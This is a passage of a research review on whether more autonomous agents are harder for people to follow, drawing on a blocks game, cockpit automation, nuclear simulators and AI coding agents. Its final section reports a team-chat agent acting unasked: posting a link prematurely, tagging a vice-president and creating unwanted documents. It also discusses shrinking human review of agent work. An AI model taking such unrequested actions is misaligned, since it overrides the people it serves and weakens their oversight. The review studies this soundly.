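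Nagy and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.47 between players' predictions and their ratings of how predictable the agent was. This number matches the correlation between the four agents' average scores, so it seems to be based on four points rather than 27 people. With only four points, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would come up by chance more than half the time. It also doesn't show whether the players who felt they could predict the agent were the ones who could.

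Another Delft student project had a different flaw. Van der Kruk and colleagues measured how predictable 20 people were to an agent. Their program gave each human action a probability based on how many options the person had, and raised it to 1 if the person had sent a message that implied the action. By this measure, the average number of possible action sequences fell from about 210 million without messages to 2.8 with messages about what the person intended to do. But the scoring rule guaranteed a large difference because it treated messages as certain knowledge, and the agent never had to make a prediction that could be wrong.

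### A better test

A new experiment could keep the blocks game and vary how much the agent decides separately from how much it tells the player. The less autonomous agent would choose the rooms while the player chooses the colour, as in treatment 3. The more autonomous agent would choose both, as in treatment 4. Each agent would have a quiet version and an announcing version, making four conditions.

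The quiet versions would report every block they found or delivered, but only afterwards. Reporting every block would remove a difference from 2012, when the agent in treatment 4 sent fewer reports than the one in treatment 3. The announcing versions would send the same reports and also say what they were about to do, such as "going to look for red" or "trying room 6 next".

There are 24 possible orders for four conditions, so 48 players could play all four games with two players in each order. During each game the experimenter would freeze the screen twice, at random moments after the first three minutes, and hide both the map and the messages. The player would then answer three questions:

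- What is the agent carrying?
- Which colour will it try to deliver next?
- Which room will it enter after the one it is in or heading for now?

The last question is about a step the agent hasn't announced yet, so players couldn't answer it just by remembering the agent's latest message. Each player would answer only six questions per game, but 48 players would give 288 answers in each condition. Players would also say how confident they were in each answer, to show whether they knew when they were guessing.

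A useful baseline would be a program that answers the same questions using only the rules of the game, the messages and what the player had seen. Its score would show how well a perfectly attentive player could have done. When a player did badly, a low score for the program would mean the information wasn't available to the player, while a high score would mean the player had missed or forgotten something.

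After the last game, players would rank the four conditions twice, once for knowing what the agent was doing and once for anticipating what it would do next. They would also rate how often they had known enough to choose their own next move. That rating would have the usual problems of rating scales, but it would at least address whether players' knowledge was "sufficient", as the definition of opacity puts it.

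Players should also rate their workload, because announcements take time to read. When Nagy and colleagues tested their version of the game on two people, the agent and its messages were too fast for them, and the researchers had to slow everything down. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that unmanned vehicle operators' awareness fell by about 20 per cent as their workload rose. An agent that announces everything could make its partner less aware by keeping them too busy.

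The main comparison would be how much awareness falls from the less autonomous agent to the more autonomous one in each version. If it fell only with the quiet agents, that would suggest silence is the cause, while a similar fall in both versions would suggest the cause is autonomy itself.

Collecting both rankings and scored predictions is most useful if the two disagree. Players might rank the autonomous announcing agent low for awareness but predict its actions as well as they predict the other agents' actions. They would then have lost confidence without losing knowledge, and more announcements might not help. It would be worse if they ranked the agent high but predicted its actions badly, because players who wrongly think they know what the agent is doing have no reason to check.

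## Why would more autonomy make an agent harder to follow?

People may lose track of a more autonomous agent for several reasons. Better communication could remove some of them, but others would remain even if the agent reported everything.

### Whoever gives an order knows what it was

A player who tells the agent to find a red block, instead of sending it to a particular room, no longer knows where the agent is going. This happens however the designer builds the agent, so the player's initial loss of knowledge comes from autonomy itself.

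Information theory can measure the loss. If a person gives n options the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, their uncertainty in bits is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. When the player names the next room, that room has a probability of 1 and H is zero. When the agent picks one of the nine rooms and the player has no idea which, each room has a probability of 1/9 and H is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. This is the maximum for nine rooms, because anything that makes some rooms more likely than others lowers H.

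If the player learns that the agent has already searched four rooms and won't go back to them, five rooms remain and H falls to log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits. If the player also knows where the agent is and that it always goes to the nearest unsearched room, H falls to zero, or to one bit if two rooms are tied for nearest. The agent has the same freedom in all of these cases. That freedom sets the player's maximum uncertainty, and the information the two share determines how much of it remains.

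Knowing the rule doesn't help a player much without knowing the agent's position. A player could try to trace the agent's route from the start of the game, but the agent stops searching when it finds the right block, and the player can't see when that happens. If each room has a one-in-three chance of containing a red block, the chance that the agent is still searching after three rooms is (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. A player who traced the route perfectly and assumed the agent was still searching would be wrong about 70 per cent of the time. One message saying that the agent had found a red block would correct the mistake. Players got that message in treatment 3 but not in treatment 4.

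So the agent can replace the lost knowledge cheaply, at least for its next step, since naming one room removes all 3.2 bits.

The number of bits doesn't measure how much it matters to know the agent's choice. If the team still needs three colours, the agent's choice of colour adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, half as much as its choice of room. Yet in the 2012 study, the duplicated blocks and most of the blocked doorways appeared only when the agent began choosing colours.

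### The agent acts on information the person doesn't have

To follow what an agent is doing, a person needs to know both its rule and the facts it applies the rule to. In the blocks game, those facts include the contents of rooms that only the agent has visited. On an airliner, they may include the airspeed, the altitude and numbers that the crew typed in an hour earlier.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked Boeing 737-300 pilots to describe times when the flight management system, the cockpit computer that can fly a programmed route, had surprised them. In 25 reports, pilots said they couldn't picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes couldn't anticipate or understand what the aircraft did. Another 28 reports were about mode changes that nobody had ordered. Typically, the pilot had set a rate of climb or descent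 that took the airspeed out of its target range. The system then switched modes to correct the speed, which could change the rate of descent dramatically.

One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet and entered that altitude in the computer, but air traffic control had them level off at 29,000. Because they didn't update the entry, the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where it should have started down. By the time they worked out why, their airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they did start the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an air traffic control alert.

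Only 135 of the 887 pilots who received the survey replied, and those with an incident to report may have been more likely to reply, so the reports show that these surprises happen but not how often. Another 54 reports were about data entry. In most of these, the computer rejected what pilots typed because three slightly different versions of its software were in use, which is a problem of clumsy design, not autonomy.

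Displaying more of the information that an agent uses may not be enough to let an operator follow it. Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants, that a computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator can't check the decisions as the computer makes them. If the operator has to follow the details, Bainbridge argues, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if these are less efficient.

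An agent would be more predictable if it used only what its partner already knew, but it would then lose the extra information that is often the reason for using an agent.

### Fewer exchanges mean less feedback

In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated for the resulting pull to the right until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

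Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, compares automated flight with an imaginary flight on which the captain hands control to the first officer. In both cases the captain is no longer flying, but a first officer who had to correct the aircraft more and more would probably have said so and wondered why. Norman concludes that the problem is a lack of feedback and interaction, not automation itself.

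Norman supports this with a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The captain became incapacitated during the approach, possibly because of a heart attack. The first officer called out that the aircraft was too low and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered, so the silence didn't seem unusual. The case shows that silence can leave a crew member badly informed even without automation, but it doesn't show that automation contributes nothing when it is present. The comparison between the autopilot and the first officer is also a thought experiment, which Norman was still planning to test formally.

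Norman's third case, which a crew reported in 1987, shows that making information visible may not be enough. Fuel was leaking from one side of an aircraft, and the autopilot turned the control wheel to keep the plane level. All three crew members could have seen the wheel turning, but nobody noticed until the second officer had commented on an odd fuel reading. When Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a simulator, the second officer again missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the accident report.

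A machine's silence about what it is doing comes from how people design it. As Norman points out, an autopilot controls the aircraft just as well if it reports nothing, so its designer can easily consider the job finished without adding any reports. Autonomy makes reports easier to leave out. An agent that needs a command at every step has to stop and wait, and the person can see from each stop how far it has got. An agent that needs no commands has no such stops, so the designer has to add another way for the person to follow its progress.

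### Automation surprises

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent". They call it an automation surprise when an automatic flight system does something the crew didn't expect, or fails to do something they did. Crews usually discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays. For example, they may notice that the aircraft has flown through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then there may be little time to recover.

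Woods and Sarter say that surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together: the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the crew have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and they get weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Only the first condition concerns autonomy. Training can improve the crew's understanding, and design can improve both their understanding and the feedback.

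Some evidence suggests that pilots who understand automation better are surprised by it less often. In Sarter and Woods's survey, 72 per cent of the pilots who had never flown another aircraft with a computerised cockpit agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, compared with 42 per cent of the 19 who had. All of them were flying the same type of aircraft, so the displays are unlikely to explain the difference, though 19 pilots is a small group.

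Even trained pilots understand some automation behaviour much better than others. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events. Depending on the event, between 19 and 86 per cent gave a complete and correct explanation. An agent can therefore be much harder to follow in some situations than in others, even at the same level of autonomy.

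### People stop watching what they no longer control

Someone who steers a machine by hand constantly compares what it is doing with what it should be doing and corrects the difference. Engineers call this a control loop. When automation takes over the corrections, the person is "out of the loop" and may lose track of what the machine is doing, even if all the information is still displayed.

One reason is that people are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. Bainbridge cites laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. She adds that operators will not monitor automation effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants make operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what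 they are. In a later essay, Norman argues that automation is most dangerous when it does nearly everything, because its supervisors become complacent.

The other reason is that people learn about a process by controlling it. According to Bainbridge, experienced operators remember their predictions and decisions about the process, including what they plan to do next, rather than raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build, and operators who control a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it is doing. A person who suddenly has to take over from automation hasn't had that time. Endsley likewise lists the change from active to passive processing as a cause of lost awareness, separate from poor vigilance and changes in feedback.

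Lack of practice at making decisions seems to be the loss most likely to come from autonomy itself. An operator who reads the current temperature on a display still gets no practice at predicting it. Inattention depends more on circumstances. It should be worst when the automation is very reliable and the person has nothing to do except watch. A teammate who needs to know which block the agent is carrying has a much better reason to pay attention. Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and reports no new experiment, so the paper doesn't establish how large either effect is.

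Boredom and complacency can't explain much of the 2012 result, because the games were short and the players were busy fetching blocks throughout. Their screens also never showed the agent, so they couldn't have become lax about watching it. Players may have remembered less of what the agent had done because they made fewer decisions for it, but the experiment didn't separate this effect from that of the missing information.

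### A more capable agent may do something unexpected

A chess player who faces a much stronger program can confidently predict the result but not the program's next move. If the player could reliably predict its moves, the player could make the same moves and play equally well. An agent that is much better than its teammate at a task will therefore sometimes do things the teammate wouldn't have thought of, even if the teammate can predict the result.

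Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argue in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that agents' intelligence and autonomy make people less confident that they can predict them. Someone can lack this confidence even when an agent is predictable. They also suggest that making agents more adaptable might make them less predictable. If a system keeps changing to suit its operator's working style, the operator may find the changes confusing and become reluctant to adapt to it in return.

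The agent in the blocks game had neither problem, because it followed one simple rule and never changed it. A cleverer agent might walk past the nearest room because searching two others first would make the whole route shorter. Its partner would still expect the team to collect all the blocks, but would find it harder to guess where the agent was going. If the agent also revised its method after each game, what its partner had learned about it in the first game could be wrong by the third.

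A more autonomous agent is harder to follow mainly because of its self-sufficiency, which is its ability to do the task. A chess program that only suggests moves will suggest the same surprising moves that it would play. However, the person sees a suggestion before anything happens. A self-directed agent, which acts without waiting for approval, gives no such warning unless it announces its next action. Even then, the announcement doesn't help the person predict the action after that, and a full explanation of the agent's method may be too complicated to use.

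Of the five causes, this one creates the most direct conflict between an agent's performance and its predictability. It also has the least direct evidence, and the 2012 experiment didn't test it.

### Autonomy can also make an agent easier to anticipate

A robot vacuum that cleans in straight lines is more autonomous than one that a child steers with a remote control. It is also much easier for everyone else in the room to avoid. The child knows where the steered vacuum is going next, but the others would have to predict what the child will do.

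If the blocks game had a third player, and one of the others chose the agent's rooms without telling anyone, the third player could be uncertain by up to 3.2 bits, the same as if the agent had chosen for itself. The uncertainty comes from somebody else making the choice, whether a person or a machine. An agent that follows a known rule could be easier for the third player to predict than one that follows a teammate's changing orders.

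Even the player giving the orders might find the agent easier to predict when it follows the nearest-room rule. A player who directs the agent room by room knows its next destination but may not have decided on the one after that. Under the rule, a player who knows the agent's position and which rooms it has searched can work out its whole route until it finds the block. Klein and colleagues observe that people readily hand tasks over to simple, deterministic mechanisms whose design makes them transparent.

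The 2012 experiment gives this argument only slight support. Some players said they preferred treatment 3 because the agent was "predictable", even though it chose its own rooms. But they may have been comparing it with treatment 4, and players on the whole felt less aware as the agent's autonomy increased. The experiment also could not detect a benefit to other teammates, because each team had only one person, who gave the orders.

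Reliable behaviour isn't enough to keep a person well informed, however. The autopilot on the China Airlines flight had the clear goal of keeping the aircraft stable, and for a while it did, despite the failing engine. The crew had good reason to expect the aircraft to keep flying normally, and its steady flight gave them little sign that the autopilot was running out of ways to keep it stable.

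## Does the same loss appear with robots and industrial automation?

In 2004 and 2005, scientists in Pittsburgh used a robot called Zoë to explore the Atacama Desert in Chile. They couldn't watch it work, so they had to work out where it was and what it had done from the data it sent back.

Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, observed this collaboration over two years, at three levels of robot autonomy. They looked for failures of common ground about the robot's surroundings, plans and actions. When the robot had little autonomy, these failures occurred mostly because the scientists lacked context, such as what the ground around it looked like. When it had more, the cause was more often that the scientists struggled to understand why it had done something.

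Players in the blocks game didn't know where the agent was or what it was carrying, and a short message could have told them. Explaining why a robot acted takes more information. If a robot stops short of its destination, its position doesn't show whether it met an obstacle, ran low on power or misread the instruction. The scientists would need to know which, because they would send the robot around an obstacle but wait if its power was low.

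However, observers can record only the misunderstandings that come to light. A scientist may wrongly believe the robot has followed the plan and never find out, and an observer would probably miss the mistake too. The field study is therefore better at showing what kinds of problem arise at each level of autonomy than how many.

### The lumberjack hypothesis

Researchers who study industrial automation have mostly asked a different question, which is how people's performance changes when a machine takes over more of their task and what happens when the machine then fails. They call the amount it takes over the degree of automation, which depends on which stages of the work the machine performs and how much of each stage it performs. In a hospital, for example, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or give the treatment through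 an infusion pump. Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes how much of the decision-making stage a machine performs.

According to the lumberjack hypothesis, a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but makes performance worse when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. The hypothesis also predicts that people lose situation awareness as automation increases, which would help explain why they cope badly with the failure.

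The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises and defends the analysis.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Within each experiment, it ranked the conditions once by degree of automation and once by outcome, giving two conditions different outcome ranks only if their outcomes differed significantly in the statistical sense. It then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two sets of ranks that runs from −1 to 1, and averaged the taus across experiments.

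Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people perform significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which don't differ significantly. Of the three pairs of conditions, two show better performance with more automation and one is tied, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. If an experiment compares only two conditions and finds a significant difference, tau is 1 or −1, however small the difference is. The averages in the table therefore show how consistently an outcome rose or fell with automation, but not by how much.

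| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance on other tasks at the same time | 8 | 0.29 | 0.042 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

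The benefit in routine work is well supported. Twelve of the 16 experiments found it, three found no effect and one found the opposite. There is less evidence that performance is worse after a breakdown, but it is fairly consistent. Five of the nine experiments found this effect, and only two found any sign of the opposite, one of them negligible.

The result for situation awareness is much less secure. Five of the 11 experiments found that awareness fell as automation increased, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The p-value of 0.049 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.10. One of the five experiments that found a loss was unpublished at the time, and leaving it out weakens the average tau to −0.22 and raises the one-sided p-value to about 0.10. The meta-analysis advises caution about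 this result because statistical power was so low.

The method probably understates the effects in one respect, because an experiment too small to detect a real difference counts as a zero. Several small studies whose results all go in the same direction can therefore still average near zero.

### Is there a point where the losses begin?

The meta-analysis also looked for a point at which automation becomes much more harmful. It selected six experiments in which some versions of the machine only analysed information and others helped choose the action. The average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in these experiments, compared with −0.34 overall. If this is right, people recover much better from a failure when they have been choosing the actions themselves.

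This would fit the idea that handing over decisions causes the trouble. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers in Berlin ran both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Two studies that agree are some evidence, but not enough to establish a general boundary.

Awareness doesn't show the same jump. Three of the six experiments measured awareness, and only one of those three found a loss. Their average tau is −0.24, slightly weaker than the average for all 11 experiments. So these experiments provide no good evidence that people lose awareness when a machine begins to choose actions.

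The meta-analysis also tested whether clear displays of what the automation was doing protected people when it failed, which bears directly on whether the harm comes from autonomy or from a lack of information. It found no such pattern, but it had so few experiments that it could easily have missed one, and it did not conclude that displays make no difference.

### Which awareness do these experiments measure?

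A pilot who knows the aircraft's altitude but not which mode the autopilot is in has good awareness of the task and poor awareness of the machine. The reverse can happen when the pilot knows that the autopilot is holding an altitude but has forgotten which one.

Opacity concerns awareness of the machine, but the meta-analysis grouped both kinds of awareness together. Some of the experiments it included tested what people knew, some asked people how aware they felt, and some counted errors such as following the machine's bad advice or missing a problem it had failed to report.

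Errors are a questionable measure of awareness. A person may follow bad advice because they don't know the state of the plant, because they don't understand how the adviser works, or because they are busy and decide to trust it. In the last case, they might be able to say exactly what the machine was doing. Because the researchers inferred poor awareness from the errors, they also can't use those errors as independent evidence that poor awareness leads to poor performance.

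What people needed the awareness for also matters. Johnson and colleagues expected the team in the blocks game to get slower at the highest level of autonomy, even though the agent never failed. The lumberjack hypothesis instead predicts that performance will keep improving as automation increases, as long as the machine works. The meta-analysis supported that prediction and found no medium degree of automation that gave the benefits without the costs.

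Each prediction could still be right about a different kind of work. In many of these experiments, the machine helped with the person's own task, such as finding a fault, and the person used its answer or checked it. As long as the answer was right, the person lost little by not knowing how the machine had reached it. Players in the blocks game had to fit their actions around the agent's, so not knowing what it was doing could slow them down even when it did everything correctly.

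### Expert operators in a nuclear control room

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the experiments used anyone else, and that one of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The meta-analysis has a situation awareness result for three of these four experiments, and all three results are zero. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that results from students on laboratory tasks may not apply to professionals who run complicated systems.

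The worry is reasonable, but a zero here means only that the experiment found no significant effect. One of the three experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition, so those two had little chance of finding one.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, ran a more realistic test with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. The crews carried out procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three versions of a computerised procedure system, each automating a different amount of the work. In each scenario, a valve failed to close, and the crew had to deal with it.

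According to the lumberjack hypothesis, crews with more automation should have had less work, lower situation awareness and more trouble handling the fault. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the fault. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation instead of decreasing.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides from an earlier talk by the same researchers (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), gives statistics for what appears to be the same experiment, which dates from 2002. The overall test for awareness was on the edge of significance (F(3, 63) = 2.68, p = 0.05). Those numbers imply that the version of the procedure system explained about 11 per cent of the relevant variation in awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning report a much larger effect of 30 per cent, but from a test for a steady trend across the four conditions.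 The 63 degrees of freedom also imply that the analysis treated operators as separate cases, although members of the same crew talk to each other and are likely to give similar answers.

Even so, this one result would change the meta-analysis a lot. Jamieson and Skraaning calculate that their experiment has a tau of 1 for awareness under the meta-analysis's ranking method. Adding it to the other 11 would reduce the average from −0.29 to −0.19 and raise the one-sided p-value to about 0.17. This change reflects the ranking method, which turns a borderline result into a perfect correlation, as much as it reflects the awareness of nuclear operators.

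### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues replied that it was not, and several of their objections are convincing.

Wickens and colleagues point out that the valve failed but the procedure system didn't. The lumberjack hypothesis concerns people who depend on automation that then stops working or gives wrong answers. The crews in the simulator still had a working aid that could help them handle the fault, so there was little reason to expect more automation to make them worse at it. Wickens and colleagues also note that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether crews got the benefit in normal operation that is supposed to accompany worse performance in a failure.

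The study also had only eight crews, so a comparison of two versions would reliably detect only a difference larger than about one standard deviation. Fault handling may therefore have been affected even though no significant effect was found. But the small sample can't explain away the awareness result, because small samples make effects harder to find, and Jamieson and Skraaning found one in the wrong direction.

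The dispute about awareness matters more here, and it is about what the researchers asked. After each scenario, operators judged which of eight measurements of the plant, such as a pressure or a temperature, were important. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. They think the questions partly tested general knowledge of the plant, which operators had before the scenario started.

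General knowledge can't fully explain the result, since the operators presumably knew as much about nuclear plants under one version as under another. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning also defend the questionnaire by arguing that its scores respond to changes in the scenario and that it worked well in another experiment. But by the end of a scenario, a crew has had time to work out what went wrong, so its answers at that point may be weak evidence of what its members knew when the valve stuck. Each crew also faced a stuck valve in all four scenarios, and probably expected another after the first.

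Neither side in this argument addressed opacity. The questions were about the plant, not about what the procedure system was doing, which step it had reached or what it would do next. An operator might understand the plant better because the automation frees up time to look at it, and still lose track of the automation.

The operators' own ratings suggest that something like this may have happened. As the automation did more, they rated their cooperation with it lower (F(3, 63) = 14.69) and reported more of the difficulties of being out of the loop (F(3, 63) = 5.12). Both effects were clearly significant, and the effect on cooperation was the largest in the study. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance hadn't changed. Wickens and colleagues reply that the ratings came closest to addressing the question the study was supposed to answer.

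They are right about that, though the ratings have some of the same limits as the rankings in the blocks game. An operator who dislikes giving up control may rate cooperation low without having lost any information. Poor cooperation and trouble carrying out a procedure also differ from losing track of what a machine is doing. Still, experienced professionals in a realistic control room felt less comfortably in touch with automation that did more, much as students did with a block-carrying agent.

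A procedure system may also be unusually easy to follow. It goes through written steps that a licensed operator already knows, so the operator can often predict the next one. The blocks agent also followed a simple rule, but its partner couldn't see the rooms where it applied the rule.

### Two other simulator studies

The 2018 slides cover other experiments that went against the hypothesis. In one, at a simulator owned by the French electricity company EDF, people carried out procedures more efficiently when these were automated. Automation had no detectable effect on their awareness, their workload or how well they dealt with failures. But the statistics imply that there were only about six participants. Most were engineers, not licensed operators, and they could choose not to use the automated system.

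The other study, from 2009, involved much more autonomy. The automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power by itself, and the operators stepped in when something failed. Researchers used awareness scores, task performance, video and interviews to look for moments when a crew had lost track of what was happening. An expert on the plant also pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to be out of the loop. The search produced 17 probable cases, but after reviewing them with experts, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

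This is interesting because the operators had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant, which should have made it harder to follow. However, the experiment varied other things, including how much information the automation gave about itself, and had no less automated version for comparison. It shows that highly automated control needn't cause obvious trouble in a simulator, but not whether the crews would have been better informed if they had done more themselves.

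A further study in the slides shows how hard it can be to tell which of two real situations is more automated. Experts had sorted six nuclear scenarios by level of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done. They tried counting the devices' actions, adding up the time the devices were active, and subtracting the operators' manual work. Different formulas could produce almost any ordering of the scenarios. A laboratory experiment avoids this problem by holding the task constant, but in a plant, the automation and the operators' tasks usually change together.

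### What counts as a failure?

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the critique and stood by their conclusion that there is no good evidence for the lumberjack hypothesis in complex work. Wickens and colleagues had concluded, more mildly, that whether the hypothesis applies there is still an open question. "Open" seems the better description, because the studies of experts are few and small.

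In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson use aviation cases to argue that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly, as a machine that suddenly stops working. The 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam fits their argument. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was at ground level when it was still almost 2,000 feet up, and the automatic throttle responded to that reading as designed, cutting the engines' power as it would for a landing.

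This partly answers the objection about the valve. Automation depends on external sensors and equipment, and someone in a cockpit or control room has to cope with the result whichever part is at fault. The answer is incomplete because the procedure system in the simulator kept giving crews sound help, while the throttle on flight 1951 made things worse.

The Turkish Airlines case also shows why a failure differs from a loss of awareness. The crew would have been better off if the throttle had made the same mistake but clearly shown why it was acting as it did. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), one of 15 published commentaries on *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, similarly argues that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, both when the automation breaks down and when it works as designed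 but still contributes to an accident.

A control-room experiment could test this fairly directly by asking operators about the plant and the automation separately. The experimenter would freeze the simulator halfway through a procedure and ask whether the relief valve is open, which step the procedure system is on, and what the system will do next. If more automation improved answers about the valve but worsened those about the procedure system, Jamieson and Skraaning's awareness result and their operators' complaints would both make sense.

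## Can people keep track of AI agents that work alone for hours?

The procedure system in the nuclear simulator followed written steps that its operators already knew. An agent built on a language model has no list of steps written in advance, because the model chooses each step after receiving the result of the last one.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a shop's checkout page. The language model, a program that has learned to produce text, reads the request and writes some brief reasoning and a tool call, which is an instruction to do something such as open a file or run a command. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text. The model then reads everything so far and writes another tool call. This repeats until the model writes a final message instead of a tool call, perhaps reporting that it has fixed the fault and all the tests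 pass.

The developer can then look at a log of the tool calls and their results, the final message, and the changed code. Agents that operate a web browser may also show a plan and screenshots.

Players of the blocks game had much less than this. The developer can also ask the agent why it did something, but the agent acts faster than anyone can read. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched agents operate a screen. Eight of them described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

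Many users don't watch their agents at all. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that some users let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work for more than forty minutes at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says it is practical to leave newer models running for hours. A developer can also start several agents at once and then do something else.

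### An agent in the team chat

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) is a study of an agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months. It could read a team's chats and shared documents, file bug reports, schedule meetings and write documents, and it often did these things without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, mostly software engineers, and deliberately included people who liked the agent and people who didn't.

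The agent often surprised its teammates. One morning, developers found many comments in which the agent had treated differences between old and new versions of documents as errors. It turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody wanted. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs and posted a link to a poster before its maker was ready to show it. One participant said they had to "watch its every action at the moment".

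Most of these are failures of judgement, which people could see as soon as they happened. The agent had more freedom than it was competent to use well, so Johnson and colleagues would call it over-trusted, not opaque.

Two other complaints are more directly about opacity. One participant told the agent to respond less often. It agreed, but the participant had "no idea where that updated in her memory" and called the agent a black box. Another said that when the agent reacted to a request for help in the chat, colleagues wrongly assumed that somebody was dealing with the problem and said nothing. The team would have been better informed if the agent had stayed silent, so more communication from an agent doesn't always make people more aware.

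The agent also helped people keep track of each other. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one a colleague had posted a month earlier, which had been lost in the chat. The lead approved it. Participants also used the agent to manage changing project information and pass information between teams, and one called it a "lifesaver". An agent that is hard to predict can therefore still help its teammates keep track of projects and each other.

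Qadri and colleagues didn't compare the agent with a less autonomous version or test what people knew, so their study can't show that the agent's autonomy made people less aware of it. Some of the authors had built the agent, although the interviewers had not.

### Approvals, interruptions and reviews

Much of the evidence about coding agents comes from records of how people use them. Anthropic examined how often people let Claude Code work without approving its actions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its work steps compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

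Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who use a tool 750 times may differ from those who try it and stop. Anthropic adds, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the change may be people adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

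These figures don't show what users knew. Someone who never interrupts may be following every step and approving of it, or may not be watching at all. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) points out that a person who delegates a lot but steps in promptly may oversee an agent better than one who delegates little and inspects nothing.

Reviews of finished code leave a similar record. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can read and comment on before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output. By the end of the study, the company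 labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

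These developers' colleagues almost certainly know less about each change than they used to. In April 2026, about a third of the changes had no human reviewer, up from about a ninth. But the study doesn't record how carefully the agent's closest teammate, the developer who gave it the task, read the result. Reviewers who approved a change without commenting may also have read it carefully.

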